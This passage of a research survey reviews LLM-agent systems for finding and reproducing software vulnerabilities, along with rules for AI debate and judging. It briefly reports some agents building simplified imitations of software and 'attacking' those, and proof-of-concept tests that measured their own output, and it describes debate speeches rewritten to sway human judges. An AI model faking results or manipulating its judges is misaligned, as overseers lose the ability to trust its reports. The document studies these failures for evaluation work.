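With two lines per function, the auditor reversed 186 of the verifier's 870 verdicts, nearly all of them from "vulnerable" to "safe". It was right in 105 cases, where the function was a fixed version, and wrong in 81, where the vulnerability was real. Reversing the same number of "vulnerable" verdicts at random would have been right about 87 times, so the audit adds some information, but not much. It raised the number of correct pairs from 94 to 122 by removing many false alarms, but it also dismissed the 81 real vulnerabilities.

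The auditor identified 621 errors in these reversals, more than three per verdict. The most common error (18.8%) was flagging code because it resembled a dangerous pattern, without showing that an attacker could exploit it. Misunderstanding what the code does and trusting something without evidence each made up 16.4%. Only 1.8% of the errors were invented evidence. Fang and colleagues infer that a closed set of evidence largely stops models from making things up, and that misreading is now the main problem.

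The pattern is plausible, since a false citation is easy to catch when the auditor has the cited lines. But the auditor produced these counts, and 44% of its reversals were wrong. A further 4.2% of the errors involved protections that were not on the path in question, which is close to invention. Without a count for a system that has no trace, we can't tell how much invention the trace prevented.

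### Proving that a check is absent

The 81 wrong reversals were most common with three kinds of flaw: writing outside a buffer, reading outside a buffer and using a null pointer. In all three, the flaw is usually a missing check. The verifier can cite the line that does the damage, but it can't cite a check that isn't in the code. When the verifier used the missing check as evidence, the auditor tended to call the argument speculation.

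AEGIS's conflicting instructions make this worse. The verifier must treat any check outside the trace as nonexistent. The auditor's instructions, however, describe an incomplete trace as neutral and list concluding "vulnerable" mainly because no protection is visible as an error. The auditor can therefore rule against the verifier for following its instructions exactly. This "absence-as-evidence" error made up 11.8% of the errors the auditor named.

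Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function from a Linux network driver that reserves memory in proportion to a number of pages. The verifier argued that a huge page count could overflow the calculation, since the trace contained no limit on the count. The auditor replied that the trace did not show where the page count came from and changed the verdict to "safe". Fang and colleagues count the reversal as a mistake because the function is labelled "vulnerable".

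The printed code appears to have a different flaw, though. The function reserves the memory and then performs a lookup, and if the lookup fails, it exits without releasing the memory. If the fixing commit repaired this leak, the verifier reached the right label with the wrong argument, and the auditor was right to reject that argument. Scoring by labels alone hides such cases, and MAVUL's stricter test of VulTrial suggests they may be common.

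A separate experiment suggests that models often reject true claims that something is missing, even when they can see the whole function. In *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat checked individual statements against a function's code. It rejected 2% of the true statements that a condition protected an operation, but 45% of the true statements that some protection was missing. Some of those rejections may be sensible, because a missing check can be harmless, and the experiment used only one model. Still, an auditor with the same tendency would make the kind of mistake that AEGIS's auditor makes.

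Proving that a check is missing is harder than proving that it exists, partly because quoting one line proves that it exists, while proving that it is missing requires looking everywhere it could be. Someone who claims a check is missing can narrow the search by citing one complete path. In the example of `store` without lines 4 and 5, the path consists of the line where a network message arrives, the call that passes its length to `store`, and the copy. An opponent can then refute the claim by pointing to one effective check on that path.

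A defender who says that the callers make the function safe has more to prove, because every caller whose input an attacker can influence has to perform the check. For a helper function with hundreds of callers, the defender would reach AEGIS's limit of 50 functions long before covering them all.

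## Past vulnerabilities as guides to new code

A debater who claims that a check is missing has to know which check to look for. Past vulnerabilities can help, even if nobody has reported a flaw in the disputed code.

*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Cyrus, an open-source mail server. In CVE-2021-32056, a permission check sat inside a block that ran only when a mailbox was present, so the server skipped the check when there was no mailbox. Zhu and colleagues turned this case into a general rule that operations like this one must always check the user's permissions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four searches for code that might break the rule. One search led to another file, where a `goto` statement jumped past the permission check when a user renamed certain mailboxes. Cyrus's developers reproduced the flaw in a test and fixed it, and it became CVE-2025-56538.

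The older record is direct evidence about the code it describes, but only an analogy for the renaming function. It gave the researchers a reason to look for misplaced permission checks, but the proof came from the `goto` statement and the developers' test. If the function had checked permissions before the jump, the new claim would have been false even though the old record was accurate. A poor match doesn't show that code is safe either, since the code may be flawed in a new way.

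Analogies between new code and past vulnerabilities are often worth following. Zhu and colleagues report that Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, counted 18 flaws disclosed in 2022 that attackers had used before a fix existed. At least half were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. The count excludes code that resembled an old flaw but was safe, so a judge can't use it to estimate how likely similar code is to be vulnerable.

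### Vul-RAG: comparing causes and fixes

*Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A language model reads past CVEs in the Linux kernel, with the code before and after each fix, and writes down what the code was for, what caused the flaw and how the fix removed it. For a new function, Vul-RAG retrieves cases in which the code had a similar purpose. It then checks, one case at a time, whether the new function contains the same cause of the flaw and whether it already contains the fix. It labels the function vulnerable if, for any case, the cause is present and the fix is missing.

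This can produce both false alarms and missed flaws. Programmers can often repair a flaw in several ways, so a safe function may lack the fix from the retrieved case. A function can also contain the fix for one old flaw and still have a different flaw. When Zhu and colleagues ran Vul-RAG with ten cases per function, it reached a verdict within the first three cases for 53% of functions, and 88% of those verdicts were "safe". It identified the actual flaw only 3.4% of the time.

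*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) repeated the original Vul-RAG experiment with open models on 586 pairs of vulnerable and fixed kernel functions. The best models got 29% of pairs right, compared with 32% for GPT-4o in the original study. Kaniewski and colleagues stress that 29% is only four points above the 25% expected from guessing, and conclude that better models hardly help.

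The net pair score gives a more favourable picture. The paper also reports the average of two rates, the share of vulnerable functions found and the share of fixed functions cleared. Doubling this average and subtracting 100 gives the net pair score. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the average was 60%, so its net score was about 20 points. Guessing would usually score within six points of zero. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-3B got 24% of pairs right, only five points fewer than QwQ-32B, but its net score was about 8. The models therefore differed more in net score than in the share of pairs they got right.

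However, some of this success may not come from analogy. In the 2024 version of the test, Du and colleagues put one function from each CVE in the test set and left any others from the same CVE in the training set. The later version, which Kaniewski and colleagues used, splits the pairs at random and builds the collection from the training part. In both versions, a retrieved "past" case can concern the same flaw being tested. According to Zhu and colleagues, Vul-RAG also receives the weakness type in advance, which someone judging new code wouldn't have.

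The retrieved knowledge may be more useful to people. In a user study by Du and colleagues, participants classified 77% of functions correctly with Vul-RAG's explanations and 60% without them.

### VulInstruct: from past cases to general rules

VulInstruct, the system behind the Cyrus search, retrieves rules as well as cases. Some of the rules come from 1,338 fixes in many projects. For example, one fix made the messaging library libgadu check that a security certificate belonged to the server it was contacting. The resulting rule, that programs must make this check, later helped VulInstruct find the same omission in the web filter e2guardian. VulInstruct writes other rules during the analysis, after searching about 173,000 CVE entries for flaws in the same project or in similar software. It uses only entries older than the flaw under test. A model scores each retrieved item for relevance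 from 1 to 10, and VulInstruct discards anything below 6.

The rules can point a model to a danger it would otherwise overlook. In one function, a model had checked a text comparison only for logical errors. A rule about security-sensitive comparisons led it to consider timing too. If a comparison stops at the first wrong character, the time it takes can reveal how much of a secret an attacker has guessed. Rules can also help the side defending the code. In another case, a model had called a standard cryptographic function insecure, and a rule confirmed that the code used it correctly.

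A rule that fits almost any program can also produce false alarms. Fang and colleagues report that VulInstruct, running on DeepSeek-V3, flagged 85.7% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul and 80.7% of the fixed ones. One of VulInstruct's rules requires every media decoder to validate the limits of its input. Most decoders leave some of this checking to other functions, so a judge shown only one function can find an apparent violation both before and after a fix.

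Zhu and colleagues' own figures are quite different because, as in MAVUL's stricter test, they counted a vulnerable function as found only if the model named the real flaw. They counted a false alarm on a fixed function only if the model reported the flaw that the fix had removed. By this count, VulInstruct found 37.7% of the flaws and raised false alarms on about 30% of the fixed functions. If both papers describe the same runs, VulInstruct flagged something else in roughly half of the fixed functions. Some of those alarms may concern real flaws that nobody has reported, but half of the functions are unlikely to contain one.

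The 80.7% alone doesn't show that the rules caused the alarms, since DeepSeek-V3 might flag most functions without them. Tests of other models with and without VulInstruct give better evidence. With the rules, gpt-oss-120B found 31% of the flaws instead of 18%, but its false alarms rose from about 7% to 18%. Its net pair score barely changed, from 10.1 to 11.8 points, so the rules mostly made it more likely to label code vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1's net score rose more, from 4.4 to 13.7. It found 33 more flaws, but it also raised 11 more false alarms, mostly because it detected the old flaw but not that the fix had removed it.

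### CLEAR: linking past cases by cause

Yun, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, combine a collection of past cases with a debate. A language model first breaks each case into a chain of four elements. The older Cyrus flaw would give a chain like this:

- Entry point: a logged-in user asks the server to write an annotation.
- Precondition: the request involves no mailbox.
- Root cause: the permission check runs only when there is a mailbox.
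- Intent of the fix: check permissions on every write.

Each chain also carries its CWE type. The intent of the fix is there to help the agents recognise a repaired function.

CLEAR then links the chains to one another in two ways. Within groups of related CWE types, it connects each element to the five most similar elements of the same kind, such as one precondition to other preconditions. A language model also reads short stretches of several chains and adds a link wherever an element of one case could lead to an element of another. Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar cause, and two security researchers on the team who checked a sample gave the similarity links 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the model's links and 4.8 for the chains themselves.

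The collection comes only from PrimeVul's training set, which is older than the test set. When CLEAR receives a new function, four agents use the collection in turn:

1. The collector identifies the function's entry points and finds the five most similar ones in the collection. It follows their links, then asks the model whether each linked element is relevant to the new function. If nothing survives this filter, it searches again by precondition and root cause.
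2. The claim agent proposes a specific vulnerability by matching the function to the retrieved chains.
3. The critic tries to refute the proposal, for example by showing that a precondition from the old case does not hold in the new function.
4. The judge weighs both arguments and the retrieved cases, gives a verdict and names the weakness type.

Unlike AEGIS's agents, none of these agents sees the rest of the project. The past cases can suggest that a length needs checking, but the agents cannot tell whether a caller already checks it.

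### How much CLEAR's collection helps

Yun and colleagues tested CLEAR on 433 PrimeVul pairs. Every system in the table ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, except in the last row. The net score is in points, and all other figures are percentages of pairs.

| System | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 19.2 | 4.6 | 67.7 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
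| CLEAR's agents without the collection | 8.1 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 40.2 | −32.1 |
| One agent, most similar whole case | 4.6 | 85.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| One agent, most similar separate elements | 6.0 | 87.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Vul-RAG | 8.8 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 10.4 | −1.6 |
| VulTrial | 8.3 | 76.7 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| CLEAR with GPT-5 mini | 27.5 | 3.2 | 61.4 | 7.9 | 19.6 |

CLEAR can tell vulnerable functions from their fixed versions to some extent. It got 19.2% of pairs right, less than the 25% expected from coin flips, but it flagged only 24% of the vulnerable functions and 13% of the fixed ones. Random guesses that flagged functions equally rarely would get about 15% of pairs right and reverse another 15%. CLEAR got 83 pairs right and reversed 37, a difference that guessing would almost never produce.

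The collection appears to more than double the pair-correct rate, from 8.1% to 19.2%, but the lower figure is a poor baseline. Agents that merely lacked knowledge would reverse about as many pairs as they got right, but these agents reversed 40.2% of pairs, about five times as many as they got right. Swapping all their verdicts would have given a pair-correct rate about twice CLEAR's. Perhaps the agents' instructions work badly when there are no retrieved cases to discuss, or perhaps the program misread some of the verdicts. Either way, much of the apparent gain may come from fixing this fault.

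A second test, on 66 pairs of Java functions, is easier to interpret. Averaged over ten runs, the agents got 14.4% of pairs right without the collection and 21.4% with it, while the net score rose from 0.9 to 10.2 points. This suggests that the past cases help. Still, ten points is only about seven pairs, and repeating the runs does not add more functions to the test.

Yun and colleagues also removed one kind of element at a time. On PrimeVul, removing any one of the preconditions, root causes or fix intents cut the net score from 10.6 points to about 3, while removing the entry points cut it to 6.9. The model can probably work out the entry point from the function itself. The other three scores are too close to show which element matters most.

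The single agents with simpler retrieval flagged both versions in 85% to 87% of PrimeVul pairs, and their net scores were close to zero. Yun and colleagues conclude that several agents working together are essential. But the comparison changes the retrieval method as well as the number of agents, so it can't separate the two effects.

### Why CLEAR calls most pairs safe

CLEAR labelled both versions safe in 67.7% of pairs, whereas VulInstruct flagged most functions as vulnerable. Yun and colleagues found two causes. Sometimes the collector retrieved cases from an unrelated area, and the critic used them to raise objections that the judge accepted. At other times, the model wrongly classified simple error handling, such as a test for a null pointer, as real protection against the attack.

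The two systems' opposite tendencies probably come from how they use evidence. VulInstruct looks for any broken rule, and it has many rules to check. CLEAR's claim agent has to match the function to a past chain, and the critic then challenges the match. But showing that a function differs from an old case removes only one reason for suspicion, so the judge still has to examine the function's code before calling it safe.

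With GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, CLEAR made fewer errors. It got 27.5% of pairs right and its net score rose to 19.6 points, but it still cleared both versions in 61% of pairs. AEGIS got a similar share right, 28.0%, using a different model. GPT-5 mini might also have done well without the past cases, but no run tested this. On the Java pairs, GPT-5 mini scored almost the same as GPT-4o mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CLEAR got 19.4% of PrimeVul pairs right but reversed 22.4%, so it did no better than guessing.

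### Why VulTrial scores lower here

VulTrial's 8.3% is far below the 18.6% (81 of 435 pairs) reported in its own paper. Widyasari and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, while Yun and colleagues ran every system on the smaller GPT-4o mini so that differences between models would not affect the comparison. On the smaller model, VulTrial flagged both versions in 77% of pairs, compared with 41% on GPT-4o.

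CLEAR's reported improvement of 131% is over the weaker version of VulTrial, which runs on GPT-4o mini. On GPT-4o, VulTrial gets nearly as many pairs right as CLEAR does on GPT-4o mini, but its net score is lower, at 7.1 points against 10.6. Using the same model for both systems is the fairer test of their designs, but it may favour CLEAR if VulTrial's instructions depend on abilities that the smaller model lacks.

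### Past cases in written reports

Retrieved cases can also help a model explain a flaw. *RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves passages from 70 Project Zero reports and 1,321 CWE entries, then writes a report on the flaw's cause, a possible attack and a fix. The system ran on Falcon models with up to 34 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the reports on structure, factual accuracy, reasoning and the proposed fix, giving an average score of 54%.

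All 105 test programs contained a known vulnerability, so the score does not measure how often RAVEN would write a convincing report about a nonexistent flaw in safe code. That is the error a judge would most need to catch if a debater submitted the report as evidence.

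## Running the code to check what the texts say

A past vulnerability suggested where to look for a new flaw in the Cyrus mail server, and a test then confirmed it. Records, documentation and source code describe what a program does or should do, while a test shows what it did with one input.

### What one run can prove

The earlier `store` example copies safely for every length from 0 to 64, but a length of −1 triggers the flaw. Normal runs are therefore weak evidence of safety unless they cover every relevant kind of input.

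Calling `store` directly with −1 shows that the function can overflow, but not that an attacker can make it do so. To show that an attacker can, a test has to start where outside data enters the program, for example with a network message.

The test may also be faulty. CVE-Genie, Ullah and colleagues' system for reproducing known vulnerabilities, writes a script to check whether each attack worked. Its first script for the sqlparse flaw accepted any failed run whose output contained the word "RecursionError", so a program that printed the word and then stopped with an unrelated error would have passed. After a critic objected, the second script checked that the installed version was older than 0.5.0 and that the error came from sqlparse's own code.

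Running the same test before and after the fix is another safeguard. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns CVE records into working test environments. Each security test must detect the flaw in the original program and stop detecting it once the fix is in place. This ties the result to the right flaw, but the fix may still be incomplete. For CVE-2021-21384, security experts wrote a fix that blocked dangerous file paths only in the Unix style. It passed their own test but failed CVE-Factory's, which also tried Windows-style paths.

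### Refute-or-Promote: reviewers who try to reject

Agarwal studied how argument and testing work together on real software because AI was producing a large number of plausible but wrong bug reports. The curl project, for example, closed its bug bounty after the share of confirmed reports fell below 5%. In Agarwal's procedure, Refute-or-Promote, AI agents try to reject each suspected flaw before anyone reports it.

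The study lasted 31 days and covered seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. In its final form, the procedure works as follows:

1. **Preparation.** Agents study past vulnerabilities in the target and similar projects, and find the parts of the code that developers change most often. They work on the latest stable release, since maintainers often dismiss reports about unreleased code.
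2. **Search.** Several agents look for flaws in separate parts of the project, each with different background material. An agent must explain why its own candidate might not be exploitable.
3. **First review.** One agent argues that the flaw is real, and two try to refute it. The candidate survives if the supporter has a plausible case and neither opponent can refute it from the code.
4. **Second review.** Two agents support the surviving candidate and three oppose it. One opponent reads the whole case so far, another reads only the claim, and a third, running on a stronger model, reads a selective summary.
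5. **Test.** An agent runs the code to confirm the flaw. Other agents then challenge its severity score, which they lowered in eight of nine measured cases.
6. **Outside critic.** A model from another company reviews a short summary of the claim.

Agarwal makes the final decision on what to report. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can go to the outside critic with a warning attached.

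Some opponents see only the claim, not the argument for it, because a persuasive argument can influence what a reviewer checks. If the argument says "the length comes from the network, so it can overflow the buffer", the reviewer may check the arithmetic and never ask whether the length comes from the network. With only the claim, the reviewer has to trace the length independently. In the campaign on wolfSSL, an encryption library, three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. An opponent that had not seen their reasoning caught the mistake.

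Copies of one model tend to share its misconceptions, a separate problem that the outside critic addresses. On libfuse, a library for building file systems, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, as well as three bugs the agents had missed. But using a second company's model only partly solves the problem, because the models Churilov studied from different companies also shared mistakes.

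### What the rejection rate measures

Agarwal's agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure, on wolfSSL and the colour-management library lcms2, they rejected 25 of 30. These figures measure how strict the reviews were, not how accurate, because a procedure that rejected everything would score 100%. Agarwal did not measure how many real flaws the reviews rejected.

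The breakdown by stage is also approximate. Agarwal estimates that the first review rejected 63% of candidates and the second rejected 42% of the rest. Together these rates account for about 134 rejections, nearly the total, yet Agarwal also attributes about five rejections to the outside critic. One person assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and nobody checked how consistent the assignments were.

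Acceptance by people outside the study is better evidence. The security campaigns led to four CVEs and eight merged fixes without a CVE, although the CVE status of two of those fixes, both in wolfSSL, is disputed. About a third of the 36 surviving candidates therefore have outside support. Some of the others may be real flaws still under review.

### The OpenSSL flaw that everyone endorsed

The study's most instructive failure came before testing was required. Agarwal deployed more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, the encryption library. They reported a "padding oracle" in its code for CMS, a format for encrypted messages. A program with this flaw responds differently to well-formed and malformed encrypted messages, and an attacker who can tell the responses apart may gradually uncover a secret.

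The paper says in one place that more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed the flaw, and in another that ten dedicated reviewers did. Probably ten of the more than 80 agents in the campaign examined this claim closely. The ten included a senior arbiter. The proposed severity score was 5.9.

Another agent, with no memory of the discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned the same values in both cases with a wrong key, so an attacker could not have told the two cases apart from those values.

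All the reviewers had assumed that a message that passed the format check would yield the correct key and therefore a visibly different result. This is true of the original message, but the altered messages an attacker would send can pass the format check and still yield a wrong key. A later integrity check then rejects them, just as it rejects malformed messages. More reviewers would not have helped if they had made the same assumption. After this failure, Agarwal made the test a required stage.

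In June 2026, however, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed a real padding oracle in its CMS decryption function, CVE-2026-42768, which Alex Gaynor of Anthropic had reported in April. The flaw depends on how an application calls the function and what the attacker can observe afterwards. OpenSSL rated it low severity because it knew of no application that would expose the flaw to a remote attacker and thought such an application very unlikely to exist. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42768* (2026) includes a score of 3.7 from CISA.

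It is unclear whether Agarwal's agents had proposed the same weakness. The test refuted their argument under the conditions it used. It could not show that the CMS code had no padding oracle, and a judge who concluded that in March would have been wrong.

### The lcms2 flaw that everyone rejected

The reviewers made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a library that many PDF viewers and some versions of Java use. An agent had found a calculation that could overflow when the library read a colour profile. In the fourth round, every reviewer voted against reporting it because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and would have no plausible way to deliver one.

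Agarwal overrode the vote and had an agent search instead for inputs that would make the flaw practical. It found one of 4.8 KB, about 36,000 times smaller. The reviewers had assumed that the smallest file they could think of was the smallest possible. The flaw was recorded as CVE-2026-41254. A test could not have supported the claim any earlier, because nobody had a suitable input to run.

*A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a similar misjudgement from the project's own history, a developer's 2023 note that "Overflow here is harmless". The note was right about some inputs but wrong about others, and one of those crashed several PDF programs and Java when the code ran on it. A debater who quoted the note accurately to defend the code could therefore have been wrong.

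The maintainer noticed the bug before Agarwal's agents did, and corrected it in unreleased code in February and March 2026 without mentioning security. Agarwal reported it in April, and the tests showed that the released versions were vulnerable. In a later update, Agarwal (2026) noted that the fix had come out in version 2.19 on 24 April and that the National Vulnerability Database had raised the severity score from 4.0 to 7.5.

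False reports can make maintainers less likely to consider true ones. The maintainer closed Agarwal's private report without a reply. James (2026) wrote on a security mailing list that the project now deletes such reports unread because so many are spam.

### A test that measured its own output

A test can also report a flaw that it created. In the wolfSSL campaign, an agent wrote a program to show that the library leaked secret data. The program reported a leak, but the value it detected came from its own calculation, not from wolfSSL. Agarwal calls this "PoC self-contamination". A PoC, or proof of concept, is a small program that demonstrates a flaw.

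This error is easy to miss because the run produces the result the accuser predicted. Agarwal's remedy was to require that tests measure the target's behaviour and not their own by-products. One way to check is to replace the suspect library with a version known to be safe. If the test still reports a leak, the test itself is causing it.

### The C++ standard, where no test decides

In the C++ campaign, the agents looked for defects in the text of the language standard. As with other standards, running a program can show only how existing compilers have interpreted the text, not what it ought to require.

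Agarwal's agents used such differences as clues. They submitted 587 small programs to several compilers, noted where the results differed, and compared them with the standard. If two compilers accept a program and a third rejects it, at least one is probably wrong, but finding out which requires checking the standard. If the standard is unclear or mistaken, only the committee that maintains it can decide which behavior is correct.

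The campaign considered about 23 possible defects and confirmed about 20, all but one of them editorial. The committee accepted one defect into its working draft, and the editors merged five corrections. The agents also found three places where compilers did not follow the standard.

Reviewers rejected four false alarms. One was the deliberate design decision that several agents from the same model family had confirmed as a defect. The decision was recorded only in a change log, so more retrieval would have helped, rather than more testing.

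Agarwal thinks the C++ work contributed to the OpenSSL failure. The agents had learned to reason from text because they had no alternative, and they kept doing so with OpenSSL, where they could have run the code.

### One operator and a changing procedure

Agarwal ran the study alone, alongside a full-time job, for about $250 in subscription fees. That figure excludes Agarwal's labour. Agarwal chose the targets, revised the rules and rescued the lcms2 flaw, and states that the agents found no vulnerability on their own, so someone with less security experience might get worse results from the same agents.

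The procedure also changed during the study. The OpenSSL campaign alone produced 56 rules, each a response to a particular mistake or near miss, and about 30 of them carried over to wolfSSL. Agarwal never ran the procedure with one part removed (an ablation), so the results cannot show how much the separate reviewers, the outside critic or the compulsory test each contributed.

Agarwal does offer a before-and-after comparison. The first OpenSSL campaign produced no CVEs. The second, which began on 29 March with compulsory testing, is supposed to have produced CVE-2026-34183, a flaw that lets a remote attacker exhaust a program's memory. But according to OpenSSL's advisory, Agarwal reported the flaw on 18 March. If both dates are right, the improved procedure cannot explain the discovery.

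The individual cases are stronger evidence than the totals. The OpenSSL test shows that running the code once can overturn a unanimous argument, whatever else was changing at the time. Measuring how often this happens would require a controlled comparison in which the same agents judge the same claims with and without a test.

### Rebuilding a known flaw from its record

Testing a claim about a known vulnerability requires a working copy of the old software, and the published record often doesn't explain how to build one. CVE-Genie, running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reproduced about half of the vulnerabilities in its main test, although the advisories for 49% of them included no demonstration of the attack.

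Ullah and colleagues tested how much each part of the record helps CVE-Genie reproduce vulnerabilities, using 15 that it could reproduce with full information. It reproduced 11 without the security advisory, 10 without the fixing commit, and 9 with only the short CVE description. The sample is too small to show whether the advisory or the commit helps more, and missing information would probably reduce success more on harder cases.

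Many attempts to reproduce a vulnerability fail before anyone can test the flaw. CVE-Genie reproduced 38 of a varied set of 60 vulnerabilities over repeated runs. The main obstacles were software that would not build and runs that exceeded the time limit. Some projects' installation instructions were wrong. Flaws in web applications were the easiest to reproduce, and memory flaws in C and C++ were among the hardest. The PrimeVul pairs are also in C and C++, so tests may be hardest to obtain for the kind of code that the debate experiments use most.

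A reported success also needs checking. When the real software would not install, some models built a simplified imitation and attacked that. CVE-Genie uses critics to look for such shortcuts. Without the critics, the number of correct reproductions among the 15 easier cases fell to 8, and false reproductions became more common. *CVE-Factory* also hides the tests from the agent that builds the software, so that the agent cannot tailor the environment to them. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) also found that agents working on 80 web vulnerabilities often ran the attack code without triggering the flaw.

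Newer systems succeed more often on some collections and much less often on others. CVE-Factory, which uses Claude models, reproduced 66.2% of 454 vulnerabilities from May to December 2025, according to manual checks. In choosing these vulnerabilities, Luo and colleagues favoured records with public demonstrations or fixes, so the rate for all CVEs would be lower. In *ReproBench* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tried to reproduce 30 vulnerabilities from scratch. Only 11 of the 150 pairings of model and vulnerability scored close to full marks for triggering the flaw in the real target. Many failures involved devices whose built-in software was unavailable or hard to run on an ordinary computer.

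A debater who counts a failed reproduction against a record would therefore have to show that the vulnerable version was running and that the test reached the disputed code. A reproduction that fails at first can sometimes succeed after more searching. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes 27 vulnerabilities that researchers reproduced after combining details from several incomplete public reports.

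## Rules for citing and checking evidence in a debate

A debate needs a rule about which side must prove a disputed fact, such as which version was running when a reproduction failed. It also needs rules about who looks for evidence, who checks quotations, when a debater may introduce new material, and whether the judge may decline to decide. Researchers have rarely tested these rules separately, so most of the support for them comes from theory, individual cases and studies of judges.

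### Who searches

If the debaters search for the evidence themselves, each has a reason to find what the other left out. This works least well when both debaters are copies of one model, because they tend to overlook the same files.

Judges who search for evidence themselves depend less on the debaters, but they may not know what to look for, like the non-programmers in the New York University pilots.

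A neutral agent, such as CLEAR's collector, gives both sides the same material, so neither can win by hiding a document. But if the agent misses a caller that checks a length, neither debater can cite it. A sensible compromise is to let a neutral agent gather the first batch and let either debater ask for more, as MAVUL's analyst looks up more code after an objection.

### Checking quotations

Irving and colleagues set the condition that revealed material cannot be a lie. One way to meet it is to highlight verbatim quotations, as in the hidden-story debates of 2023. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar check in debates between language models. A program compared each quotation with the hidden passage and showed the judge whether it matched.

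The same check is easy to build for code. A debater gives the file, the line and the version, and a program compares the text. AEGIS's auditor similarly confirms that each cited line exists.

A match proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. In the earlier `store` example, a defender could accurately quote the length check, `if (len > 64)`, but leave out the declaration three lines above, which allows `len` to be negative. The opponent should therefore be able to extend any quotation, and the judge should see the surrounding function. A quotation from the wrong version can also pass unless the program compares it with the installed code.

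The program cannot check a paraphrase because there is no quoted text to compare with the source. If a debater writes that "the documentation guarantees escaping" without quoting the documentation, the judge should treat the statement as an unsupported claim.

### Late evidence, the burden of proof and "undecided"

Some debates limit both sides to the same fixed material. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), both debaters worked from one detective story and could not bring in outside facts or introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. These rules prevent a debater from producing a document when the opponent can no longer reply.

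In a debate about code, a closed file can exclude the fact that would settle the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value for one input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version is installed. Under a closed file, the debaters could not have introduced the documentation or evidence of the version at that point. A better rule for code would admit late evidence that answers a specific statement, as long as the opponent can reply.

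The burden of proof determines which side wins when the evidence is inconclusive. In that case ReasonVul favours the defender, while AEGIS's verifier favours the accuser. The right default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A team deciding whether to release a payment system may want the defender to prove that the code is safe. The curl developers, who closed their bug bounty after too many wrong reports, would want the accuser to prove the flaw.

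Letting the judge abstain, with a verdict of "cannot be decided on this evidence", prevents a debater from winning just because a file is missing. Abstention is most useful when the judge names the missing fact, such as "the installed version", because somebody can then look it up. However, a debater who expects to lose may raise doubts until the judge abstains. Designers could reduce this incentive by scoring an abstention against whichever debater had access to the missing fact and did not supply it.

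### How style sways human judges

The detective study gives a reason to have such rules at all. Liu and colleagues generated debates about four stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, without changing the facts of the story. They used four methods:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive;
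- verbosity, which makes the speech longer and adds another supporting reason;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- technical or legal jargon that adds no information.

Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, so we can't tell from this study which method works best.

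Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so ordinary jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Part of this gap may come from the stories, because the speaking order was fixed within each one. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. The two figures average 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are this unsure may be unusually easy to sway.

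About 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could identify the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for readers who could not identify it. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. This is only a correlation, but it makes it worth testing a rule that is easy to apply, which is that the judge must name the piece of evidence the verdict rests on. Equal word limits would prevent most verbosity, and running each debate in both speaking orders would expose verdicts that depend on who goes first. Liu and colleagues also suggest checklists, which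 have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent.

The participants could not open the story to check a claim, but a judge of code can usually open the cited file. That should help, although some of the AI judges described earlier were given the program and still did not trace it.

### Cross-examination: checking one step

If style can sway a judge who reads a whole debate, giving the judge less to read may help. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines and calculates "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the correct verdict.

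They represent the question as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The debate, called cross-examination, has three steps:

1. The claimant writes down the value of every gate, ending with the answer.
2. The critic either accepts this or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed value and its two claimed inputs, and checks whether they fit.

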